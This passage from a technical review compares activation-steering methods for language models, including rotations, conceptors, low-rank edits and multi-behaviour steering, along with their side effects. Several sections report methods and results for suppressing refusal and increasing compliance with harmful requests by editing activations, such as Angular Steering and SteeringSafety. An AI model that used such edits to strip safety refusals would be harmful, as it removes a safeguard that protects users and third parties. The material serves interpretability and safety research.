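A rotation can also stop between two days. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B and compared moving along it with moving in a straight line. Probability passed through the days in order along the curve, but often jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight path.

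Outputs along the curve strayed less from the model's natural outputs than those along the line. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was 2.8 times smaller on the curve on average. But both paths end at the same activation, so the curve helps only if the user wants to stop partway. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a curve fitted through labelled months overshot the model's natural outputs, and a path learned without labels stayed closer to them.

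Stopping partway between two weekdays may not mean much. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) made the same kind of edit at layer 2 in *Spokes, not a Ring*, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle, from "early" to "late", changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

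Their results also suggest that rotating about a fixed centre is inaccurate in ordinary web text, where the words before a weekday shift all seven representations together. Activations for the same day typically lie 0.65 radii from their average, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. The edit also rotates the shift caused by the preceding words, so the edited activation would typically miss its target by about half a radius.

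Gupta and colleagues avoid this by adding the difference between two days' average activations:

h′ = h + (c_target − c_current)

This leaves the displacement unchanged. It amounts to a table of fixed vectors, one for each starting day, so it works only if the current day is known.

### Soft projection with conceptors

A projector either keeps a direction completely or removes it. A conceptor keeps a fraction of each direction, depending on how large the example activations are along it. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compute it as

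C = M(M + a⁻²I)⁻¹, and edit with h′ = βCh

Here M is the average of hhᵀ over examples of the target task, a is a setting called the aperture, and β is a strength. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, the conceptor keeps a fraction λ/(λ + a⁻²). At their usual aperture of 0.1, a⁻² is 100, so the conceptor keeps 90% of a direction with λ = 900, half of one with λ = 100 and 1% of one with λ = 1. The conceptor has no fixed k, and a larger aperture keeps more directions.

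A conceptor can reduce variation in some directions and preserve it in others, which no shift can do. The matrix I − C does the opposite and works as a soft deletion. Two conceptors can also be combined into one that favours the directions both of them keep:

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Conceptors can't rotate, though. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, a conceptor would shrink the circle and leave every day at its original angle.

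Postmus and Abreu tested GPT-J on simple word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. For ordinary addition, they used the average activation over prompts that demonstrate the task. For mean-centred addition, they first subtracted a general average from that vector.

| Accuracy (%) | Addition | Mean-centred addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Capital cities | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 |
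| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 |
| Past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| Capitalisation | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 |

Conceptors did best on every task, but some of their lead over addition came from a poor choice of vector. Mean-centring the vector was enough to close about a third of the gap for antonyms and nearly two-thirds for capital cities. Conceptors also had two settings to tune, one more than addition. Postmus and Abreu didn't measure general ability, which matters because a conceptor rescales the whole activation.

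### Low-rank maps and learned matrices

A low-rank map reads k numbers from the activation and uses them to build the vector it adds:

h′ = h + A(Bh) + b

B has k rows, A has k columns, and b is a constant vector. The weekday rotation has this form with k = 2.

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* introduces LoReSt, a method whose edits depend on the input. In small classifiers, LoReSt did better than fixed shifts when the required change was complex, but it needed more data when the change was easy. The paper has no experiments on language models.

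LoReFT is a related method that researchers have tested on language models. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use this form of it, written here for column vectors:

h′ = h + αW₂(W₁ᵀh + b − W₂ᵀh)

The k columns of W₂ are orthonormal, and here b holds only k numbers. At α = 1, the edit replaces the activation's k coordinates in the subspace, W₂ᵀh, with the learned values W₁ᵀh + b. LoReFT is therefore a reset whose reference value changes with the activation, and simpler edits are special cases of it:

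- If W₁ and b are zero, it projects out the subspace.
- If only W₁ is zero, it resets the subspace to a constant.
- If W₁ = W₂, it adds the fixed vector W₂b.
- If k = 2 and W₁ᵀ = RW₂ᵀ, it rotates the plane.

LoRA makes a similar change to a model's weights. It changes a layer's output from Wx to Wx + αW₂W₁ᵀx, where x is the layer's input and W₁ and W₂ are narrow learned matrices. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) changes the language a model writes in by adding a learned low-rank map to a fixed shift.

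The most general linear edit, h′ = Ah + b, can mix all d directions. Singh and colleagues' covariance-matching map has this form, but it comes from a formula instead of training. When d is 4,096, A has about 16.8 million entries, compared with about 33,000 parameters for a rank-4 LoReFT edit and 4,096 for a fixed shift, so learning a full matrix takes much more data.

A trained edit may also use fewer directions than it could. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that LoRA had learned something close to a constant steering vector. Single vectors extracted from it matched its performance in early layers, although they gave more variable results and generalised less well.

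### Rotation towards a behaviour

*Angular Steering* rotates activations within a plane to control refusal. If b₁ and b₂ are orthonormal vectors spanning the plane and P is its projector, the edit is

h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

This edit rotates the activation's component in the plane to the angle θ without changing that component's length. Unlike a shift, it can give activations of very different lengths the same angle. It wouldn't advance the weekdays, because it would send all seven to the same angle. An adaptive version edits only activations that already point towards refusal.

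The paper compares two planes. One is fixed and contains the refusal direction and the first principal component of refusal directions from different layers. The other contains the refusal direction and the current activation, so it changes with every token. The paper reports tests of general ability on six sets of 100 questions, at angles spanning a full circle.

| | Fixed plane | Plane containing the activation |
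|---|---|---|
| General ability | Close to normal at most angles, but Qwen2.5-3B dropped between 160° and 280° | Large drops, except near 90° |
| Average perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B (2.56 unsteered) | 2.12 | 4.82 |
| Average perplexity, Gemma-2-9B (2.23 unsteered) | 2.19 | 8.30 |
| Average perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B (14.99 unsteered) | 8.77 | 3.73 |

The geometry explains most of the difference in general ability. If the plane contains the activation, then Ph = h, and rotating it to 0° or 180° leaves only the refusal direction or its opposite. At 90°, the edit is the same as projecting out the refusal direction, apart from the length. Rotating within the fixed plane changes nothing outside that plane, whatever the angle. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a well-tuned shift, which would avoid such extreme angles.

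In the paper's comparison of refusal control, tuned rotation and tuned addition scored the same on one harmfulness classifier in all six models and differed by at most 0.02 on another. The comparison used the plane containing the activation. The models normalise activations before using them, and after normalisation, adding a vector also rotates the activation in that plane, so a tie is expected. Rotation's main advantage here is convenience, since it has one angle to tune instead of a strength for each layer.

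Later tests in *Selective Steering* (2026) were less favourable. The published implementation of Angular Steering almost never stopped refusals on Qwen2.5-3B, while a different rotation did so in 85% of cases. The paper attributes the difference to a change in the activation's length. But the formula above keeps the length unchanged when b₁ and b₂ are orthonormal, so the cause may be the implementation or its settings.

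Preserving length isn't always desirable either. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared six edits that all used the same direction u, on seven models. One of them chooses a different strength for each token, so that every edited activation has the same cosine γ with u:

α = γ‖h⊥‖/√(1 − γ²) − u·h

Here h⊥ is the part of h orthogonal to u. This edit depends on the input but acts along only one direction, and it can change the length of h.

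Linear classifiers detected concepts such as sentiment as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the original activations, and hardly at all from the length alone. But length affected the quality of the text. At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer than their original length gave the lowest perplexity in every test, reducing it by a factor of up to 1.8 with little effect on control.

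### Steering vectors against LoRA and LoReFT

Wu and colleagues give the most useful comparison of rank, because they trained a single steering vector, rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 LoReFT with the same objective, RePS. It makes an answer containing the target concept more likely than an ordinary answer when the edit is on, and less likely when the edit is reversed. They used AxBench, which is scored from 0 to 2. The difference-of-means scores come from the original benchmark.

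| AxBench score | Difference of means | Trained vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer-10 concepts | 0.297 | 0.756 | **0.798** | 0.758 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer-20 concepts | 0.178 | 0.606 | 0.793 | **0.805** |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer-20 concepts | 0.322 | **0.892** | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer-31 concepts | 0.158 | 0.624 | 0.633 | **0.759** |
| Gemma 3 12B | not tested | **1.230** | 0.950 | 0.651 |
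| Gemma 3 27B | not tested | **1.269** | 0.982 | 0.436 |

The rank-4 edits did better than the single vector on the 2B model, results were mixed on the 9B model, and the single vector did clearly better on the two largest models. With an ordinary language-modelling objective, the single vector again did worse on the 2B model and better on the 12B and 27B models. Prompting beat all three edits on every model except the smallest.

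Training affected the score much more than rank did. On the Gemma 2 models, replacing the difference of means with a trained vector raised the score by 0.43 to 0.57, although both edits act along one direction. Replacing the trained vector with the better rank-4 edit changed the score by −0.14 to +0.20. A better vector doesn't always require this kind of training, since Contrastive Covariance Steering reached 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B, though with a different set of concepts.

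The single vector's wins on the larger models don't show that extra directions are harmful. LoReFT can reproduce a fixed shift at any token it edits, so its poor scores must have another cause. Several other things changed along with rank:

- Wu and colleagues applied LoRA and LoReFT at four layers and the vector at one. The LoReFT edits therefore had about 32 times as many parameters, but only 72 pairs of answers per concept to learn from.
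- LoReFT edited only the prompt's tokens, so its effect had to last for the whole answer. Answers could be 768 tokens long on Gemma 3, compared with 128 on Gemma 2, which may be why LoReFT did so badly there.
- The larger models came from a newer family, and the tests on them covered 100 concepts instead of 500.

Wu and colleagues say a more thorough search of the training settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. A cleaner test would train the same edit at ranks 1, 2 and 4, keeping the layer and tokens fixed. It would also include a rank-1 edit that depends on the input, to separate the effect of that dependence from the effect of the number of directions.

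### Predicting when one vector will fail

Measurements of the training data can give some warning that a single vector won't work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors that worked on average often had little effect on individual questions, or the opposite effect from the one intended. Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be:

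- Agreement between differences: each training pair gives one activation difference. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity.
- Separation along the vector: steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction.

The weekday example fails the first test badly. Its seven shifts have an average pairwise cosine of −1/6, but the average would be 1 if one vector could handle the task perfectly.

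Changing the format of the training prompts did not fix the problem. Braun compared vectors trained on seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but low agreement can also come from noisy pairs that differ in topic or wording. In that case, averaging over more pairs might help more than adding directions. Braun tested only fixed shifts, so the study doesn't show whether an edit with more directions would have worked on the behaviours where fixed shifts failed.

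*Curveball Steering* (2026) offers some evidence that the best steering direction may depend on the input. The method follows the curvature of the activations, so its direction changes with the starting point, and it helped most where the curvature was greatest. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best local direction varied between regions more clearly for behaviours such as seeking power than for styles such as humour, and the method also improved more on a straight shift for the behaviours. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which part of each vector can either help the target concept or activate a competing one, depending on the prompt.

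## Side effects on other behaviours and on general ability

Side effects are easiest to analyse when researchers steer towards several behaviours whose directions they know, because they can calculate how far a push along one direction also moves an activation along the others.

### Overlap between directions

The Gram matrix G, the table of dot products between the directions, shows how much they overlap. If every direction has length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are cosines. For u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8,

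G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Suppose w lists how far a user wants to move the activation along each direction. Using w directly as the coefficients of a shift moves the activation along those directions by Gw instead, where G is the matrix of dot products between them. For example, if the unit vectors u₁ and u₂ have a dot product of 0.8, setting w = (1, 0) adds u₁, which moves the activation 1 unit along u₁ but also 0.8 units along u₂.

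The correction uses the coefficients G⁻¹w, so the movement along the directions is GG⁻¹w = w. Here the coefficients are 2.78 and −2.22, and the edit adds (1, −1.33). This vector moves one unit along u₁ and none along u₂, but it is 1.67 times as long as u₁.

The correction becomes unstable as the directions get closer together. At a cosine of 0.99, the coefficients are about 50 and −50, and the corrected vector is seven times as long as u₁ and mostly at right angles to it. Errors in the estimated directions also have a larger effect. If the true second direction is one degree further from u₁ than the estimate, the corrected vector moves the activation along that true direction by −0.03 when the estimated cosine is 0.8, and by −0.12 when it is 0.99.

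The usual warning sign is a high condition number for G, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The condition number is 1 for orthogonal directions, 9 for two directions with a cosine of 0.8, and 199 at 0.99. Adding a small number β to the diagonal of G before inverting it keeps the coefficients small, but some leakage returns. With β = 0.5 in the first example, the coefficients fall to 0.93 and −0.50, and the edit moves the activation 0.53 units along u₁ and 0.25 along u₂.

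### Steering towards one value among many

Pan and colleagues tested the correction in September 2026 on questions about climate change, with sets of four to twelve values. For each value, a judge assessed whether the steered answer emphasised it more than the unsteered answer did. The score is the rate at which this happened for the target value, minus the average rate for the other values. A negative score means the other values gained emphasis more often, on average, than the target did.

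| Values in the set | Condition number | Score, uncorrected | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.4 | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 157.6 | −3.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 208.7 | −3.4% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 329.7 | 6.0% | 17.8% |

Each request in these tests named a single value. The uncorrected edit adds only that value's vector, and the corrected edit adds that vector combined with multiples of the other values' vectors. Both edits add one fixed vector, so the table doesn't compare editing along one direction with editing along twelve.

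The average gain from the correction was statistically significant for every set, but it was uneven across targets. With eight values, six targets improved, but only the gains for accuracy (from −33.4% to −3.7%) and fairness to people alive today (from 6.0% to 36.0%) were clearly larger than chance.

The condition number poorly predicted how badly uncorrected steering would do, since the score with twelve values was about the same as with four. In a separate test on medical ethics, the directions overlapped much less (condition number 5.3), yet the correction added 11.7 points, compared with 8.1 for the four climate values.

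Some of the gain may come from stronger steering, because the correction lengthens the vector at the same strength setting. Based on the published cosines, the corrected vector for social justice would be about 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected one. In a small test of different strengths, the score for uncorrected steering rose from −0.6% at the lowest strength to 11.7% at the highest, close to the 10.4% that corrected steering reached at the usual strength. Corrected steering scored higher at every strength, but with 20 questions per setting, differences of ten points could be due to chance.

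Requests for several values at once gave weaker results. Averaged over five such requests, the correction raised the score from −2.6% to 1.9%, which was not a significant change. The correction helped when the requested values had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 and hurt slightly when it was 0.76. In a follow-up with two values whose cosine similarity was 0.87, the correction lowered the score from 15.5% to 3.5%.

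This problem comes from the values that the user didn't request, although Pan and colleagues attribute it to having to separate two nearly parallel directions. If a user wants equal amounts of two values and the set contains no others, the correction leaves their coefficients equal. But if a user requests technology and future ethics from the full set, the published cosines give coefficients of about 1.1 and 1.8 for those two values and −2.1 for social justice, which overlaps heavily with future ethics. The edit then pushes hard against social justice, which the user only wanted to leave alone.

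Choosing directions that overlap less does not easily solve the problem. Linear classifiers for the same four values gave nearly orthogonal directions, with a condition number of 1.9. Steering with these directions scored 0.1% on an 8B model and 5.8% on the 3B model, where it did no better than the uncorrected difference of means.

### Adding each vector at its own layer

Researchers can also add each vector at a different layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* to steer output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They first found the best layer and strength for steering each behaviour alone. The best layers were earlier ones for language and middle ones for the other two behaviours. Adding two vectors, each at its best layer,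 steered both behaviours at once, and adding all three partly worked.

The three directions were roughly orthogonal, so there was little overlap to correct. The language and conciseness directions combined less reliably in later layers, where the cosine similarity between them was higher.

Using separate layers didn't help with the climate values, where the method scored 1.5%. But this test can't show whether separate layers reduce interference between several vectors, because each request named one value and so only one vector was active at a time.

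### A separate subspace for each behaviour

Multi-Subspace Representation Steering (MSRS) gives each behaviour its own directions and trains an edit within them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, build the subspaces as follows:

1. Average the activations for each behaviour, and take the leading singular vectors of these averages as a shared subspace.
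2. For the first behaviour, project the shared subspace out of its activations and take the leading singular vectors of what remains as its private subspace.
3. Do the same for each later behaviour, also projecting out the private subspaces of the earlier ones.

The private subspaces are therefore orthogonal, and a behaviour that varies in more ways gets more directions. The order of the behaviours matters, because later ones get only the directions that earlier ones have left unused.

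The edit is a version of LoReFT, the trained reset whose reference value depends on the activation. A small network gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, and training encourages the network to use the shared subspace and the subspace for the relevant behaviour.

On Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues compared training each behaviour in its own orthogonal subspace with training all the behaviours in one common subspace. The common subspace raised the win rate for following instructions from 0.12 to 0.30 but lowered the score for refusing unsafe requests from 0.491 to 0.451. Separate subspaces raised both, to 0.36 and 0.529. Accuracy on a test of social bias was 0.637 with either method. The separate version also had a weighting network and extra training terms, so orthogonality may not explain the whole difference.

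A second experiment kept the total rank fixed and varied how much of it was shared between behaviours. Performance was best with about 30% shared at rank 8 and 20% at rank 12, and was worse when all or none of it was shared. The way an edit divides its directions between behaviours can therefore matter even when the total rank stays the same.

An edit in several directions need not damage a model's general ability. After the edit, Llama's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 0.655 to 0.657, and its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, rose from 0.801 to 0.839. On Mistral 7B, MMLU fell by half a point and the other four scores rose. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the tests' format, since the edit is trained on labelled answers.

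Jiang and colleagues trained edits for up to ten behaviours together. Average performance peaked at two or three behaviours, with a rank of 8 to 12, and by nine or ten some behaviours were no better than without steering. Because rank grew with the number of behaviours, the decline could come from more directions, more competing goals or both.

### One rotation for several behaviours

ORBIT extends the rotation used in Angular Steering to several behaviours and needs no training. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, give each behaviour a plane, spanned by its difference of means and the main way in which its pairs vary around that difference. The planes for K behaviours together span a subspace of up to 2K dimensions, with projector P. For each token, the edit is

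h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖t

where t is a unit vector that combines the directions of only those behaviours that the activation currently opposes. If it opposes none, the edit leaves it alone.

For example, suppose two behaviours have orthogonal directions, and ignore the second axis of each plane. An activation with components (−3, −4) opposes both behaviours, so t = (0.6, 0.8) and the edit moves it to (3, 4). An activation at (3, −4) opposes only the second, so t = (0, 1) and the edit moves it to (0, 5), which also removes the first behaviour's component. Like a reset, the rotation discards most of the information in the subspace, although it preserves the activation's length. An optional extra step adds a small shift for behaviours that the activation opposes.

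The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on five traits, including deception, empathy and humour. A judge rated each trait from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Traits steered at once | Trait score, unsteered | Trait score, added vectors | Trait score, ORBIT | Coherence, added vectors | Coherence, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
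| 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 86.3 | 90.1 |

The researchers set the strength of the added vectors as high as coherence allowed, so the two methods can be compared at similar coherence. ORBIT scored higher in 16 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of behaviours. The methods nearly tied in the other two, which both involved three conversational tones at once.

Interference explains only part of ORBIT's lead, because ORBIT already did much better with a single trait. Ghasemi and colleagues think ORBIT does better because it can edit every layer, while added vectors build up from layer to layer and so work only at a few layers. If they are right, the comparison partly reflects how many layers each method edits.

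### Why deleting more directions can damage other abilities

Researchers can measure the overlap between the directions for behaviours they have identified, but they usually don't know which directions matter for grammar or arithmetic. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case many concepts must have overlapping directions. Deleting a subspace then removes part of every concept whose direction overlaps with it.

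Ablating several directions can weaken an unrelated concept even if each direction overlaps with it only slightly. Suppose a model reads the concept along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to each of five orthogonal directions. Ablating one of the five removes 9% of the concept's signal, and ablating all five removes 45%. Random directions would remove almost nothing, but directions extracted from the same prompts can all pick up the prompts' topic, tone or length.

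Although the amount of variance an edit removes enters the squared-change formula, it is a poor measure of the harm because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and a later layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 5. Deleting the first coordinate removes 99% of the variance but reduces the variance of that layer's output by only 1, while deleting the second removes 1% of the variance and reduces the output's variance by 25.

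So researchers have to test what the edited model can do, and the choice of test can decide whether they see any damage.

### Side effects of single directions

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl, provides the broadest measurements. It compares five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods remove a difference of means, one by projecting it out at every layer and the other by resetting it at one layer. The other three add a vector taken from a difference of means or a principal component.

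The researchers used each method to suppress refusal and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They then measured changes across 18 datasets. Before testing, they discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions.

An edit's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. Scores were highest for suppressing refusal, where projecting out and resetting both exceeded 50% on Llama and Qwen. Scores for bias reduction stayed below 20%, and those for hallucination depended heavily on the model.

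Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. It had larger effects on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on normative judgments, such as moral choices and political views, which changed by about 5% on two models and by more than 10% on Llama. These averages count improvements as well as losses. The largest single loss was 76%, on a social behaviour. Reducing hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

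All five methods use a single direction at each layer they edit, so effects of this size can occur with k = 1. No one kind of edit always had the best balance between intended effect and side effects. For each unit of side effect, the reset suppressed refusal more than projecting out did on both Llama and Qwen, while projecting out reduced bias more on all three models.

Applying the edit only to prompts that resemble the target cases often reduced the side effects with little loss of control. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that the side effects could occur because unrelated concepts share directions, but they did not test this.

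### What the usual measures miss

Knowledge and reasoning tests can miss damage from steering because most of their questions need only a short answer with a definite right choice. If Siu and colleagues had used only their reasoning tests, they would have concluded that steering was nearly harmless. The earlier refusal studies showed some sign of this problem, as scores changed little on general tests but clearly fell on TruthfulQA. Small tests can also miss real damage, because with 100 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about five points.

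Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality, because predictable text can be repetitive, irrelevant or false. On Llama-3.2-3B, the version of Angular Steering that damaged general ability more also lowered perplexity. Pan and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each response without the question, so a fluent answer to a different question could score well. They measured perplexities of 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with uncorrected steering and 2.60 with the correction.

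Coherence ratings can miss errors of fact or reasoning, and some are designed to exclude content. In the climate study, the fluency judge was told to ignore content and rated uncorrected steering 3.98 out of 5 and corrected steering 4.00, but the two differed by 6.5 percentage points in how often they increased emphasis on the wrong values.

Each measure of side effects can miss harm that another would detect. A reasonable minimum is a knowledge test, a task that requires a long answer, a coherence rating and tests of several behaviours close to the target.

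### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

None of the studies discussed here shows how general ability changes with the number of directions edited when control of the target is held equal. In the closest, ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues ran six standard ability tests on Llama-3.2-3B with different numbers of behaviours, and most scores stayed within three points of the unsteered model's. But they varied the number of behaviours rather than directions, and each added behaviour also changed what the edit was meant to do. Chia and colleagues' results allow a comparison at similar trait scores, but their k only shaped a single vector, and they measured coherence instead of ability.

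To plot side effects against control for different numbers of directions (k), researchers would need to keep the target behaviour and the kind of edit fixed and change only k. For each k, they would vary the strength of the edit and record both control and side effects. They could then compare the side effects at the same level of control, say 90% suppression of refusal. Otherwise, an edit with more directions may look harmful only because it is stronger, or look effective only because nobody measured its side effects.

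For a fair comparison, the edits also need to cover the same layers and token positions, since later layers can restore what an edit removed. Coverage differs between ORBIT and vectors added at a few layers, and between the two removal methods in SteeringSafety, which makes each pair hard to compare.

Edit size is harder to match for deletions than for shifts. Researchers can scale any shift to the same length, but to keep a deletion's average squared change the same at every k, they would have to remove only part of each component. Edits of the same size can do different amounts of harm, so a study should report edit size alongside the results at equal control of the target behaviour.

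A larger k can look better just because more settings were tried. SteeringSafety tries seven strengths for each added vector, from −3 to 3. The same grid over five directions would have 16,807 combinations. If 100 settings all have a true success rate of 60% and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 77% on 50 prompts. A fair comparison gives every k the same number of trials and tests the best setting on new prompts. It also uses the same method to find the directions for every k, because a single direction found by optimisation can do much less damage than one computed as a difference of means.

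Each deletion needs a random control of equal rank at the same layers. In the small models, deleting many random directions sometimes ruined performance, so a drop when k, the number of deleted directions, is large may have little to do with the chosen subspace. This control is lenient, so a second one should delete k random directions from among those with high variance, scaled so that the average squared change matches that of the original deletion. For a shift, the control is a single random vector of the same length, however many directions were used to build the original.
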